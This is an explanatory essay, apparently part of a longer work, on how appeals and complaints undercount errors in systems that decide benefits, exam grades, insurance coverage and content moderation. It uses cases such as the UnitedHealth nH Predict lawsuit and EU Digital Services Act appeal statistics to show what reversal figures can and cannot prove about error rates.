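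Claimants also had reason to object, since any bias towards refusal would harm them. Theresa Stieberger and the City of New York challenged the targeting in a separate case, *Stieberger v. Heckler* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

Judges approved 61.8% of claims in fiscal year 1981, 54.5% in 1983 and 61.5% in 1986. GAO says it does not know whether the reviews caused the fall and recovery, because the economy, the law and the state agencies' decisions were also changing.

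The targeted judges are very unlikely to have caused the fall by themselves. For 13% of judges with ordinary caseloads to lower the national approval rate by seven points, their own rates would have had to drop by about 56 points. Either many other judges also became stricter, perhaps to stay off the list, or something else caused most of the fall.

### The random sample that followed

From 1984 the agency reviewed a national random sample of approvals and a small sample of refusals that nobody had appealed. GAO followed up the 5,860 approvals in the 1985 sample. The Appeals Council reversed 231 of them and sent 298 back for a new decision, so it objected to about 9%.

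Most of those claimants eventually got their benefits. By early 1989, 92 of the 5,860, or 1.6%, were still without them because of the review. Claimants took 136 of the Council's reversals to court, and judges upheld 12. The Council had made its own errors while looking for undeserved approvals, and these were discovered because the people who lost their benefits complained.

The share of approvals that were wrong is therefore hard to estimate. The Council's 9% is probably too high, since courts and later hearings rejected so many of its objections. But 1.6% may be too low, because some claimants succeeded only with a new application, and their health could have worsened by then.

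GAO estimated that the 1985 reviews saved $6.2 million in benefits and cost the agency $2.4 million, not counting the costs to the courts. Most people whose approvals were sound waited about an extra month for their money, and those with a lawyer typically owed about $120 more in fees. An appeal delays only the person who asks for it, but a check on approvals delays some people who have done nothing wrong, unless the agency pays them while it checks. In 1988 Congress partly addressed this by providing interim benefits when the Council took more than 110 days.

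The agency learned very little from the sample. The lawsuit had made individual results so sensitive that officials abandoned plans to use them to counsel judges. After 1986 they stopped producing detailed reports. Analysts kept submitting their findings, but nobody evaluated or summarised them, so the agency could not use the reviews to tell its judges which mistakes were common.

Regulations adopted since then allow the Appeals Council to choose approvals or refusals for review at random, or because they have features that make mistakes more likely, but not because of which judge or office decided them. Members of a House subcommittee still asked in 2011 how well the agency could review judges with "unusual" approval rates, according to *SSA's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions*, a report by the agency's inspector general. That wording at least covers judges who approve very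 few claims as well as those who approve a great many.

### A random review that changed nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from US veterans whom the government has refused benefits. For more than a decade, staff lawyers checked a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions before the Board issued them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases a higher court sent back.

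The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed drafts should have been no better or worse to begin with than the rest. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this as a natural experiment, with records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed less often against the reviewed decisions, or the court should have reversed fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

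The sample was large enough to give precise estimates, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the programme's failure. Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The Board had to meet a target for "accuracy", and this worked against correcting errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers read 1,000 drafts, of which 200 contain a fault that would lead the court to send the case back. If they flag all 200, the judges can fix them, but the Board has to report an accuracy of 80%. If they flag only the 50 most obvious ones, the Board reports 95% and issues the other 150 with their faults. The sample is random in both cases, but the people who run the review have a reason to flag few faults. A company that audits its own content moderation could have the same incentive.

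According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, the researchers interviewed officials and obtained internal records under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review, so he presumably knew how the programme worked in practice. This makes the explanation more credible.

The experiment did not test two other possible benefits. The first is that judges may have written every draft more carefully because any of them might be reviewed. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions would then have improved together, and comparing them would not reveal the improvement. This effect seems unlikely to have mattered much if reviewers flagged few errors, but the random selection can't rule it out.

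The other gap is that a veteran can appeal the Board's decision to the higher court, but the government department that pays the benefits can't. So if reviewers had stopped some undeserved awards, that would not have reduced the number of successful appeals. Appeals were still the right measure for a programme meant to reduce the number of cases sent back by the court.

### Ireland's calculated grades

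In all these programmes, officials could at least try to correct both kinds of error once they found them. In 2020 the Irish government found thousands of errors in exam grades, in both directions, and chose to correct only those that had made grades too low.

The pandemic had forced Ireland to postpone the Leaving Certificate, the exams that largely decide who gets into which university course. Schools instead estimated a percentage mark for each student, and a statistical model adjusted these marks to make them comparable across the country. The model took account of each class's results in the Junior Cycle, an earlier set of national exams.

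For each class, the model was supposed to combine results in Irish, English and maths with students' two best other subjects. One faulty line in about 50,000 lines of code made it use their two weakest subjects instead. Students received their grades on 7 September, and the government announced the error on 30 September.

The minister told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that using weaker subjects raised some grades and lowered others. This probably happened because the model compared classes with one another. If two classes both averaged 80 in their best two optional subjects, but one averaged 70 in its weakest two and the other 50, the correct code would treat the classes alike, while the faulty code would make the class with the 70 average look much stronger.

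The code had two smaller mistakes. It included a civics course that it should have ignored, though this made almost no difference. If a student had not taken all three core subjects, it also filled the gap with their next best subject when it should have used a national average.

Complaints would probably not have uncovered any of this. Students could see their own grades but not the calculation behind them, which depended on the earlier results of the whole class. The Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) explains that students could appeal mistakes in how their data was transmitted and processed, but not the school's estimate or the statistical model. The company that wrote the code found and reported the main error. Department staff then found the civics error, and an American testing organisation hired to check the code found the third.

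#### Only the low grades change

The department corrected the code and reran every student's data. According to the Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* (2020), it then raised 6,870 grades for 6,100 students. Most went up by one grade in a single subject.

The errors had also made about 7,943 grades too high, O'Brien reported in the Irish Times article *Almost 8,000 higher Leaving Cert grades issued in error*. The department did not lower any of them and could not say how many students had received them.

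| | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Grades issued on 7 September | 6,870 | 7,943 |
| After the correction on 3 October | 0 | 7,943 |

The faulty code produced only about 1,070 more generous errors than harsh ones. The correction cut the number of wrong grades by 46%, but all the remaining errors were generous.

The benefits office in the earlier example also left most of its generous errors in place, because it never found them. The Irish department looked for errors in both directions but raised only the grades that were too low. That is a much smaller obstacle to understanding or improving the system, because the department still knew how many grades were too high, could tell the public, and could repair the code.

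#### Was it fair to leave the high grades?

The department's stated reason was an established practice that exam candidates do not suffer for such mistakes. There is a good argument for this practice, since the students had done nothing wrong and could not have known their grades were too high. They had also made decisions based on those grades. The deadline for accepting the main round of university offers was 16 September, two weeks before the government announced the error, so students whose grades were lowered could have lost places they had already taken up.

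University places are limited, so a student with an inflated grade may have taken a place from someone else. O'Brien reports that this was expected to cause controversy. Mick Barry, an opposition politician, asked the government how many students had lost out, but the department could not even say how many students held the inflated grades.

Students whose grades went up were promised the offer they should have had, although some might have to wait to start the course. Students whose grades had been right, but who lost a place to someone graded too high, got no such promise. They had no wrong grade to correct and, like the classmate of an over-marked student in the exam example, no way to see the error that had harmed them.

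The government could have done more for these students without lowering anybody's grade. It had everyone's correct results, so the admissions office could have worked out who would have received offers if all the grades had been right, and made extra offers to those who had missed out. Popular courses might not have had room for them all, and many would already have started elsewhere. But the argument for letting the over-graded students keep their places doesn't justify offering nothing to the students they displaced.

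Favourable errors are easier to correct when the benefit arrives in instalments. Under the 1988 law on disability benefits, a claimant who receives interim payments and then loses the case gets no further payments but does not have to return the earlier ones. The agency can correct its mistake from then on without taking back money the claimant may already have spent. A university can't easily do the same with a place on a course.

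## Automated insurance denials and the right to contest them

An insurer that stops paying for a patient's care too soon makes an adverse error, the kind that complaints should catch. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, alleges that almost nobody complains and that the company relies on this when it refuses care.

The case concerns older people who had left hospital but still needed nursing or rehabilitation. They belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, helps manage this care with a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

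### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth paid for less than three weeks of his rehabilitation and then stopped, saying more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His family appealed and lost. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died a year later.

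His estate and seven other patients or their estates allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. They say managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't.

UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict is a planning aid and that only doctors deny care. It says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but can't deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors decides the case without relying on the program.

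If that account is right, the insurer's own checks are one-sided before any patient appeals, because a doctor reviews every possible denial but a coordinator can approve care without a second review. A mistaken approval may not last long, though, because coordinators keep reviewing a patient's stay. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the dates of those reviews. The program could therefore affect who loses coverage without deciding any case, since an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

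Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims continue because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents, the Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealth promised in those documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the remaining dispute is whether a program made them instead.

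In its *Order* (2026), issued in March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much of the internal evidence they wanted, but did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company evidently became stricter, but the increase doesn't show how many of the later denials were wrong, because its earlier decisions might have been too generous.

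The case was still some way from trial in September 2026. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for presenting expert witnesses to 14 October, and the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients.

No court has ruled on how often the denials were wrong, and the court hearing this case may never need to. The plaintiffs could win by showing that a program made the decisions, or lose because doctors made them, regardless of how many of the decisions were correct.

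### Where the 90% and the 0.2% come from

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures appeared in the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), and news reports have often repeated them.

The 90% figure is an overturn rate. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed by the insurer on appeal or by federal administrative judges, and conclude that the program is wrong that often. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a client believes but can't yet prove. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company denies the claim and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

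Another of the plaintiffs' own allegations makes the 90% figure weaker evidence that the denials were wrong. They say that when a patient reaches an administrative judge, UnitedHealth usually pays or fails to defend itself, so that no case goes further and sets off a wider challenge. If so, some denials were reversed without anyone examining whether they were right.

The patients' stories don't suggest a 90% success rate either. Of the first five patients the complaint describes, Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner each won an appeal, but Kell lost a later one. Lokken, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost theirs. Five people are far too few to estimate a rate, and patients who lose their appeals have more reason to sue.

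The 0.2% comes from a different kind of insurance. The plaintiffs take it from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans that people under 65 mostly buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The study covers 2021 and includes denials for various reasons, many of them administrative. Barrows and Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) uses the same 0.2% against Humana, another insurer that naviHealth has served, so the number isn't specific to UnitedHealth. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that the company used nH Predict to refuse coverage.

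In the KFF study, insurers overturned only 41% of the denials that people appealed. Combining the 0.2% appeal rate with the 90% overturn rate mixes figures from two different kinds of insurance.

### What the two figures could prove if they were right

Suppose both figures do describe UnitedHealth. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200, and reviewers would reverse 180 of those and uphold 20. If the reviewers are always right, at least 180 denials were wrongful and at least 20 were correct, but nobody has checked the other 99,800.

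Without further assumptions, the appeals show only that the wrongful share of denials is between 0.18%, if all of the unchecked denials were correct, and 99.98%, if they were all wrongful.

In their 90% figure, the plaintiffs assume that appealed denials are typical of the rest. They say few patients appeal because most are too ill, know too little about the process or can't afford it. This gives the assumption some support, because if those obstacles have nothing to do with whether a denial is wrong, the denials that are appealed could be fairly typical.

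But whether patients appeal probably also depends on the strength of their case. A hospital worker filed Buckner's appeal, and Perry's wife, who disputed one of his denials by phone, is a doctor. People like these can often recognise a bad decision and may not bother to contest a sound one.

Among the appeals, there are nine wrongful denials for every correct one. If patients with a wrongful denial are *k* times as likely to appeal as those with a correct one, the wrongful share of all denials is 9 / (9 + *k*). This share can't be above 90% if *k* is at least 1, but we need to know *k* to narrow it further.

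| How likely a wrongly denied patient is to appeal, compared with a correctly denied one | Wrongful share of all denials |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 10 times as likely | 47% |
| 100 times as likely | 8% |
| About 5,000 times as likely, so that every wrongly denied patient appeals | 0.18% |

The last row is hard to believe of people recovering from strokes and heart surgery, but we can't tell from the appeals data which of the other rows is closest to the truth. Interviews with patients who didn't appeal might help, although many of them may not know whether they had a good case.

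A random audit would avoid the problem. If independent doctors examined 400 randomly chosen denials and found 120 of them wrongful, the estimated error rate would be 30%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points, no matter how few patients had appealed.

### Appeals across American insurers

Medicare Advantage patients appeal much more often than the lawsuit suggests, at least when the insurer refuses to approve care in advance. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Potter is a critic of the industry, but the figures come from KFF's analysis of data that insurers report to the government.

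The same calculation as before gives the following limits, again assuming that every appeal reached the right result.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures alleged against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2021 | about 0.2% | 41% | 0.08% | 99.88% |
| Medicare Advantage advance requests, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

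In the last row, the lower end of the range is more informative than the upper end. Roughly 310,000 denials were overturned on appeal, which is a serious number whatever happened in the other cases. But even with 60 times as many appeals as the lawsuit alleges, the range is 88 percentage points wide.

Some appeals also succeed without showing that the insurer misjudged the information it had. A doctor may have left a test result out of the original request and sent it in with the appeal. The patient needed the care all along, so the denial was wrong in one sense, but improving the request forms might do more to prevent such denials than improving how the insurer decides.

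A government audit produced a much narrower estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on a random sample of 250 requests for advance approval that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of these requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

An error rate of 13% and an overturn rate above 80% can both be right. If 13 of every 100 denials are wrongful and patients appeal 12 of the 100, mostly wrongful ones, reviewers could reverse about ten of those 12. This comparison is rough, because the two figures are four years apart and based on different tests, but it makes a general error rate near 80% or 90% seem unlikely. It can't establish nH Predict's error rate, because the audit covered several kinds of care, not specifically decisions to end a nursing stay.

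### How insurers and the government find wrongful approvals

The 2022 audit looked only at denials, so, like appeals, it could not find mistaken approvals. A patient who spends an unnecessary week in a nursing facility is unlikely to object, and the facility gets paid. The insurer bears the cost, at least until it sets its next premiums, so it has a reason to look for these errors itself.

UnitedHealth's repeated reviews of a nursing stay help limit overpayment because the insurer can stop paying partway through, as with the interim disability payments. But a review that ends coverage shows only that the patient doesn't qualify now, not whether the previous week was necessary. To learn how often it approves too much, a company would have to go back and check past approvals.

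Each year, the government checks a random sample of traditional Medicare claims against patients' medical records. This finds payment errors that nobody would have complained about, although many involve missing paperwork rather than unnecessary treatment.

The equivalent check on Medicare Advantage instead tests whether medical records support the diagnoses that insurers reported, because the government pays them more for sicker members. A needless nursing stay would not appear in the results. The public therefore has an estimate of how often Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refuse to approve care in advance, but no estimate of how often they wrongly approve it.

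### Laws that let people contest a decision

Legislators often respond to automated decisions by giving people a right to question them. The best-known example is Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under it, an organisation that makes certain important decisions without human involvement must let the person affected give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

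The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 lets people complain to a regulator that someone has broken the act. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them. Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, so the explanation mainly helps people decide whether to challenge the decision by another route.

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act gives residents the right to question the result when a company uses automated profiling to make an important decision about them. They can ask for the reasons, see the personal data involved and have the decision reconsidered if the data was wrong.

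| | Who can use it | Must the decision be adverse? | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based on a contract or their consent | No | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the act | No, and there need not be a decision at all | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
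| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone significantly affected by a decision that relies on a listed high-risk system | Yes, in that person's opinion, for their health, safety or fundamental rights | Start date of 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Minnesota's privacy act | A resident whom a company has profiled for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No | Since July 2025 |

Article 86 depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that Article 86 covers. Under that proposal, the article would have little practical effect before then, even though its own start date has passed.

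Of the four rights, only the right of appeal in Colorado's 2024 AI law requires an adverse decision, and the legislature postponed that law before it took effect. A borrower could use Article 22(3) to contest a loan that was too large, but hardly any borrower will. Appeals are one-sided mostly because people rarely want to contest decisions in their favor, so removing the word "adverse" from a law wouldn't do much to change this.

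Article 85 comes closest to avoiding the problem, because a competitor, a charity or an employee can complain about a system that is too generous. But they would first have to find out that it is, and outsiders rarely see individual decisions.

#### Would these rights help a patient like Lokken?

UnitedHealth says a doctor, not nH Predict, makes each denial. Article 22 might not apply to a European insurer that worked this way, because its denials might not count as automated decisions. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue the same about a predicted discharge date, but would have to prove how closely the doctors followed it.

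The AI Act has a similar gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risks for health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare. A tool that a private insurer uses to end a nursing stay doesn't clearly belong to either group.

Minnesota's act exempts medical information that federal privacy law already protects, so it would be little use to these patients even though the lawsuit is in Minnesota. They have a separate right of appeal under Medicare, which is how Kell and Buckner won, so something other than the lack of a legal right evidently kept others from appealing.

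### Duties that don't depend on a complaint

Some rules require the insurer or the developer to act before a patient complains. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity. The law does not require the same check when a program approves care, so it would still miss errors in the patient's favour. It also doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides most state rules.

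The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs for as long as people use it. This monitoring could reveal errors in both directions, but the act doesn't say that the data must include a random sample of decisions. A company that fills its monitoring reports with complaints and reported failures would still miss the errors that nobody reports. The monitoring duty is also among the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed to postpone.

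Publishing statistics is another approach. A US federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to report each year, starting in 2026, what share of requests for prior authorization they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal. These figures will make insurers easier to compare, and a sudden rise in denials should prompt questions. They will not give an error rate, for the reasons above. The EU's Digital Services Act requires similar figures from online platforms.

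In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose using the pattern of errors to decide when a company must reveal more about its system. If a program wrongly refuses people far more often than it wrongly approves them, or the reverse, the law would presume that further disclosure is due, and the company would have to show why it isn't. They argue that a company can publish its error rates without giving away trade secrets or helping people cheat.

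This would suit a case like UnitedHealth's, where the plaintiffs say that staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. A lopsided pattern isn't always a sign of self-interest, since an insurer might reasonably prefer paying for some needless care to sending home someone who can't walk. The proposal allows for this by letting the company explain itself. The main difficulty is that someone has to measure both kinds of error before the presumption can apply. Appeals can't supply those figures, so the proposal would work only alongside an audit of both approvals and denials.

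### Justice for one patient and knowledge of the system

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a right to contest a decision exists to do justice to a person, and measuring a system is a separate task. Lokken's family needed someone to look at his records and decide whether he could safely go home, not an error rate for nH Predict. An audit of 400 random denials would almost certainly have missed his case, and might have taken months to reach it even if it had been included.

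It is also reasonable that people don't have to defend decisions made in their favour. Checks on approvals can delay help for people who did nothing wrong, as the Social Security reviews did, but an audit can avoid this by examining approvals after the care has ended.

The reply defends the right to contest, but the appeals in this lawsuit did badly by the standard it sets. By the plaintiffs' account, Buckner won her appeal within a day but then needed a new referral, and her condition worsened while she waited. Kell received a second denial the day before she won her appeal against the first. Jackie Martin died three days after going home. If these accounts are accurate, the process failed them as individuals, and better statistics alone would not have fixed that.

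The reviewers who hear these appeals can restore one patient's coverage but can't order the insurer to change how it decides. A right of appeal doesn't show that the whole system is under control, even when a company or a legislator cites it as evidence. If UnitedHealth's appeals were decided quickly and accurately, the company could still not know how many of the patients who never appealed had needed more care.

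## Content moderation: what successful appeals can prove

Social media companies, like insurers, know how many appeals they granted but not how many mistakes went unappealed. Successful appeals can still prove that a company made more mistakes than it said in advance it would tolerate. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then admits on appeal that 4.7% of all its removals were, it has missed its target regardless of how many other mistakes went unappealed.

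### Two ways to complain

Users can ask for another review when Facebook removes their post, or when they report someone else's post and Facebook decides to leave it up. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives these figures for ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Who complained | Complaints | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of removed posts | 2,253,559 | 786,034 (35%) |
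| Users who had reported a post that stayed up | 1,942,363 | 190,252 (10%) |

When a platform leaves up a post that breaks the rules, the error favours the post's author, who won't object, but other users can. Complaints on a platform are therefore less one-sided than appeals to the patent office. The difference between the two success rates doesn't show that Facebook makes mistakes more often when it removes posts, because people may report posts they merely dislike.

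Some errors prompt neither a report nor an appeal. If someone posts a racist joke in a private group whose members all enjoy it, nobody reports it, because the people it insults never see it. Members of a group that swaps false cancer cures may be grateful for a post that harms them. A wrongful removal goes uncorrected if the author writes something else instead of appealing, or has already left the site.

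### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision through the platform's complaint system and then before an independent dispute body. In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

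*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the official reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of these cases. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The analysis describes the reversal rate as the closest thing the Digital Services Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", but it measures only how often platforms reversed decisions that people contested.

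According to the same analysis, 14,989 disputes reached an independent body in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. These bodies decided 7,770 of them, 85.5% against the platform. The analysis suggests that only the strongest cases get this far, or that platforms are too easy on themselves when they review their own decisions.

Default decisions probably explain much of the figure. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Platforms lost 88% of all decisions, but 59% of the 2,907 in which the Centre reviewed the content.

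The 59% average isn't an error rate either, because it depends heavily on who brings disputes and about what. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those. It disagreed in 52% of the cases about posts that platforms had removed.

### Reversals as a lower bound

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, set out what such figures can prove. Their paper is theoretical. It reports no data from Meta or any other platform, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

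When a platform reverses a removal because it was a mistake, that removal was wrongful, so there can't be more of these reversals than wrongful removals. This holds no matter who appeals. If only journalists and lawyers do, there will be fewer reversals, but each one will still correct a wrongful removal.

In the paper's example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It had declared that at most 3% of removals would be wrong, which allows 30,000 mistakes. It has admitted to 47,000, so it missed the target.

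Some reversals may not be real admissions of error, for instance because the reviewer made a mistake or restored the post as a favour. If *D* is the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals, *e* the share of reversals that were unwarranted and *b* the declared limit, the platform has missed its target when

(1 − *e*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

In the example, 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals (36.2%) would have to be unwarranted to bring the total down to 30,000. The result can therefore be used without measuring *e* exactly. To dispute it, a platform would have to argue that more than a third of the appeals it granted should have failed.

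The check also works before all the appeals have arrived, because later appeals can only add to the count. The platform in the example would pass the limit of 30,000 reversals after about 64% of its eventual total had come in. If that total were 150,000, it would pass the limit after 20%.

The lowest possible share of wrongful denials in the insurance example was the same kind of figure, but it was less useful because we had no declared limit to compare it with.

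### Which reversals count

"Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own rules, which may be bad. A reversal counts only if it concerns one of the removals in the total and the reviewer used the same evidence and standard as in the original decision.

The requirement that both counts cover the same cases is easy to break. Meta's report on Facebook lists 23.8 million removals and 786,034 restored posts, which suggests that at least 3.3% of removals were wrong. But Meta warns that some of the complaints and restorations relate to removals from earlier periods. If a faulty filter had wrongly removed millions of posts in December, many could have been restored in January, making the new half-year's error rate look higher than it was.

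Outsiders would struggle to sort this out. Platforms must publish summary reports and also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of use, but the database had only 150,000. Agarwal and colleagues expect that when a platform appears to have missed its target, mismatched records will be the most likely reason, so they recommend checking for them first.

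When an appeal succeeds because of new evidence, the reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was unreasonable. For example, an insurer may reasonably deny a claim, then approve it on appeal after the doctor adds a missing test result.

The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeal channels fall short of the Digital Services Act, partly because they don't let users submit supporting evidence, and that Meta disputes this. Such a channel is worse for users, but its reversals are better evidence of error because the reviewer can't have relied on new material from the user.

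The standard can also change between removal and appeal. Some platforms might remove a post when it probably breaks the rules but restore it on appeal if there is any doubt. A reversal would then show only that the case was doubtful, and the removal could still have been correct under the original standard. To find out how often this happens, a platform could have new reviewers judge a sample of successful appeals by the original standard, without telling them how the appeals ended.

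### Reports as a lower bound on missed posts

User reports support a similar argument about recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that a platform catches. Suppose the same platform removed 140,000 posts only after users reported them. Because it missed at least those, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, even if all 1,000,000 of its own removals were correct. It could meet a recall target of 95% only if more than 62% of the 140,000 posts were not real misses, perhaps because the rules had changed since the platform first let them through.

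The reversals lower this ceiling a little. If 47,000 of the removals were wrongful, the platform caught at most 953,000 violations, and the ceiling falls to 87.2%.

This result is more fragile than the one for removals, because the million has to include every rule-breaking post that the platform removed without a report. Suppose it covers only one automated filter, and other systems correctly removed another 2,000,000 posts of the same kind. The platform would then have caught up to 3,000,000 of 3,140,000 violations, or 95.5%, and could have met its target. Large platforms usually run several such systems, so anyone relying on the ceiling would first have to list them all.

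### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform that hasn't declared a target may still have audited a random sample of its removals. It could take the audit's upper confidence limit, roughly the largest number of wrongful removals consistent with the sample, and raise an alarm if reversals exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues say this was the first check they built, and that it doesn't work.

As long as the audit is accurate, the alarm won't go off, however bad moderation gets. Suppose 50,000 of a million removals are wrong, and an audit of 2,000 removals finds about the same share. Its upper limit for wrong removals will be around 60,000. Genuine reversals can't exceed 50,000, so they stay below the limit. If wrong removals triple to 150,000, the audit's upper limit rises to about 166,000, and genuine reversals, which can't exceed 150,000, are still below it.

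The alarm can go off only if the true number of wrongful removals is above the audit's limit, or if some of the reversals shouldn't have counted. With a standard 95% interval, an unlucky sample sets the limit too low at most 2.5% of the time. An alarm therefore suggests that the audit's sample wasn't random, that its reviewers missed errors, or that the reversals belong to other removals. These measurement faults are worth knowing about, but a declared limit of 3% works better because, unlike the audit's limit, it doesn't rise when moderation gets worse.

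Comparing reversals with the audit's central estimate instead of its upper limit would make the alarm more sensitive. But if the platform had already reversed every wrongful removal, the more sensitive alarm would go off about half the time by chance.

### When there are few successful appeals

A platform with few reversals may be making few mistakes, or its users may not be appealing, and the check can't distinguish between the two. If users can appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, reversals can never exceed 2%, so they can't show that a 3% limit was exceeded even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative, not as a pass.

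Facebook's figures suggest that these limits can be far above the share of violations a system actually catches. If the only posts Facebook missed in the first half of 2025 were the 190,252 it removed after a second complaint, it caught about 99% of violations, so 99% is an upper limit. For the next half-year, Facebook put the recall of its automated moderation at 52%, as Trujillo and colleagues report. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and systems, and the first leaves out posts that Facebook removed after a single report.

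A platform can also reduce its reversals by rejecting valid appeals. If the platform in the example wrongly rejected 20,000 of the 47,000 valid appeals, its reversals would fall to 2.7% of removals and it would appear to be within its limit, even though more users would be left with wrongful removals.

Discouraging appeals has the same effect. The Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints, and *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. If YouTube later wrongly removed a suspended user's content, that mistake would be less likely to appear among the reversals. This isn't evidence that YouTube wanted to hide its mistakes, since many of the complaints may have been unfounded.

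Independent dispute bodies offer some protection against a platform that rejects valid appeals, because they can find that the platform was wrong. But they still hear far too few cases to show how often platforms reject valid appeals, and platforms don't have to follow their decisions.

#### Estimating the missing errors

The legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer proposed a different approach in 2024. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, he also observes that complaints undercount errors, but wants to estimate the share of errors that nobody appeals and adjust for it. For example, 47,000 reversals would imply 94,000 wrongful removals if half of all wrongful removals led to a successful appeal, and 470,000 if only a tenth did.

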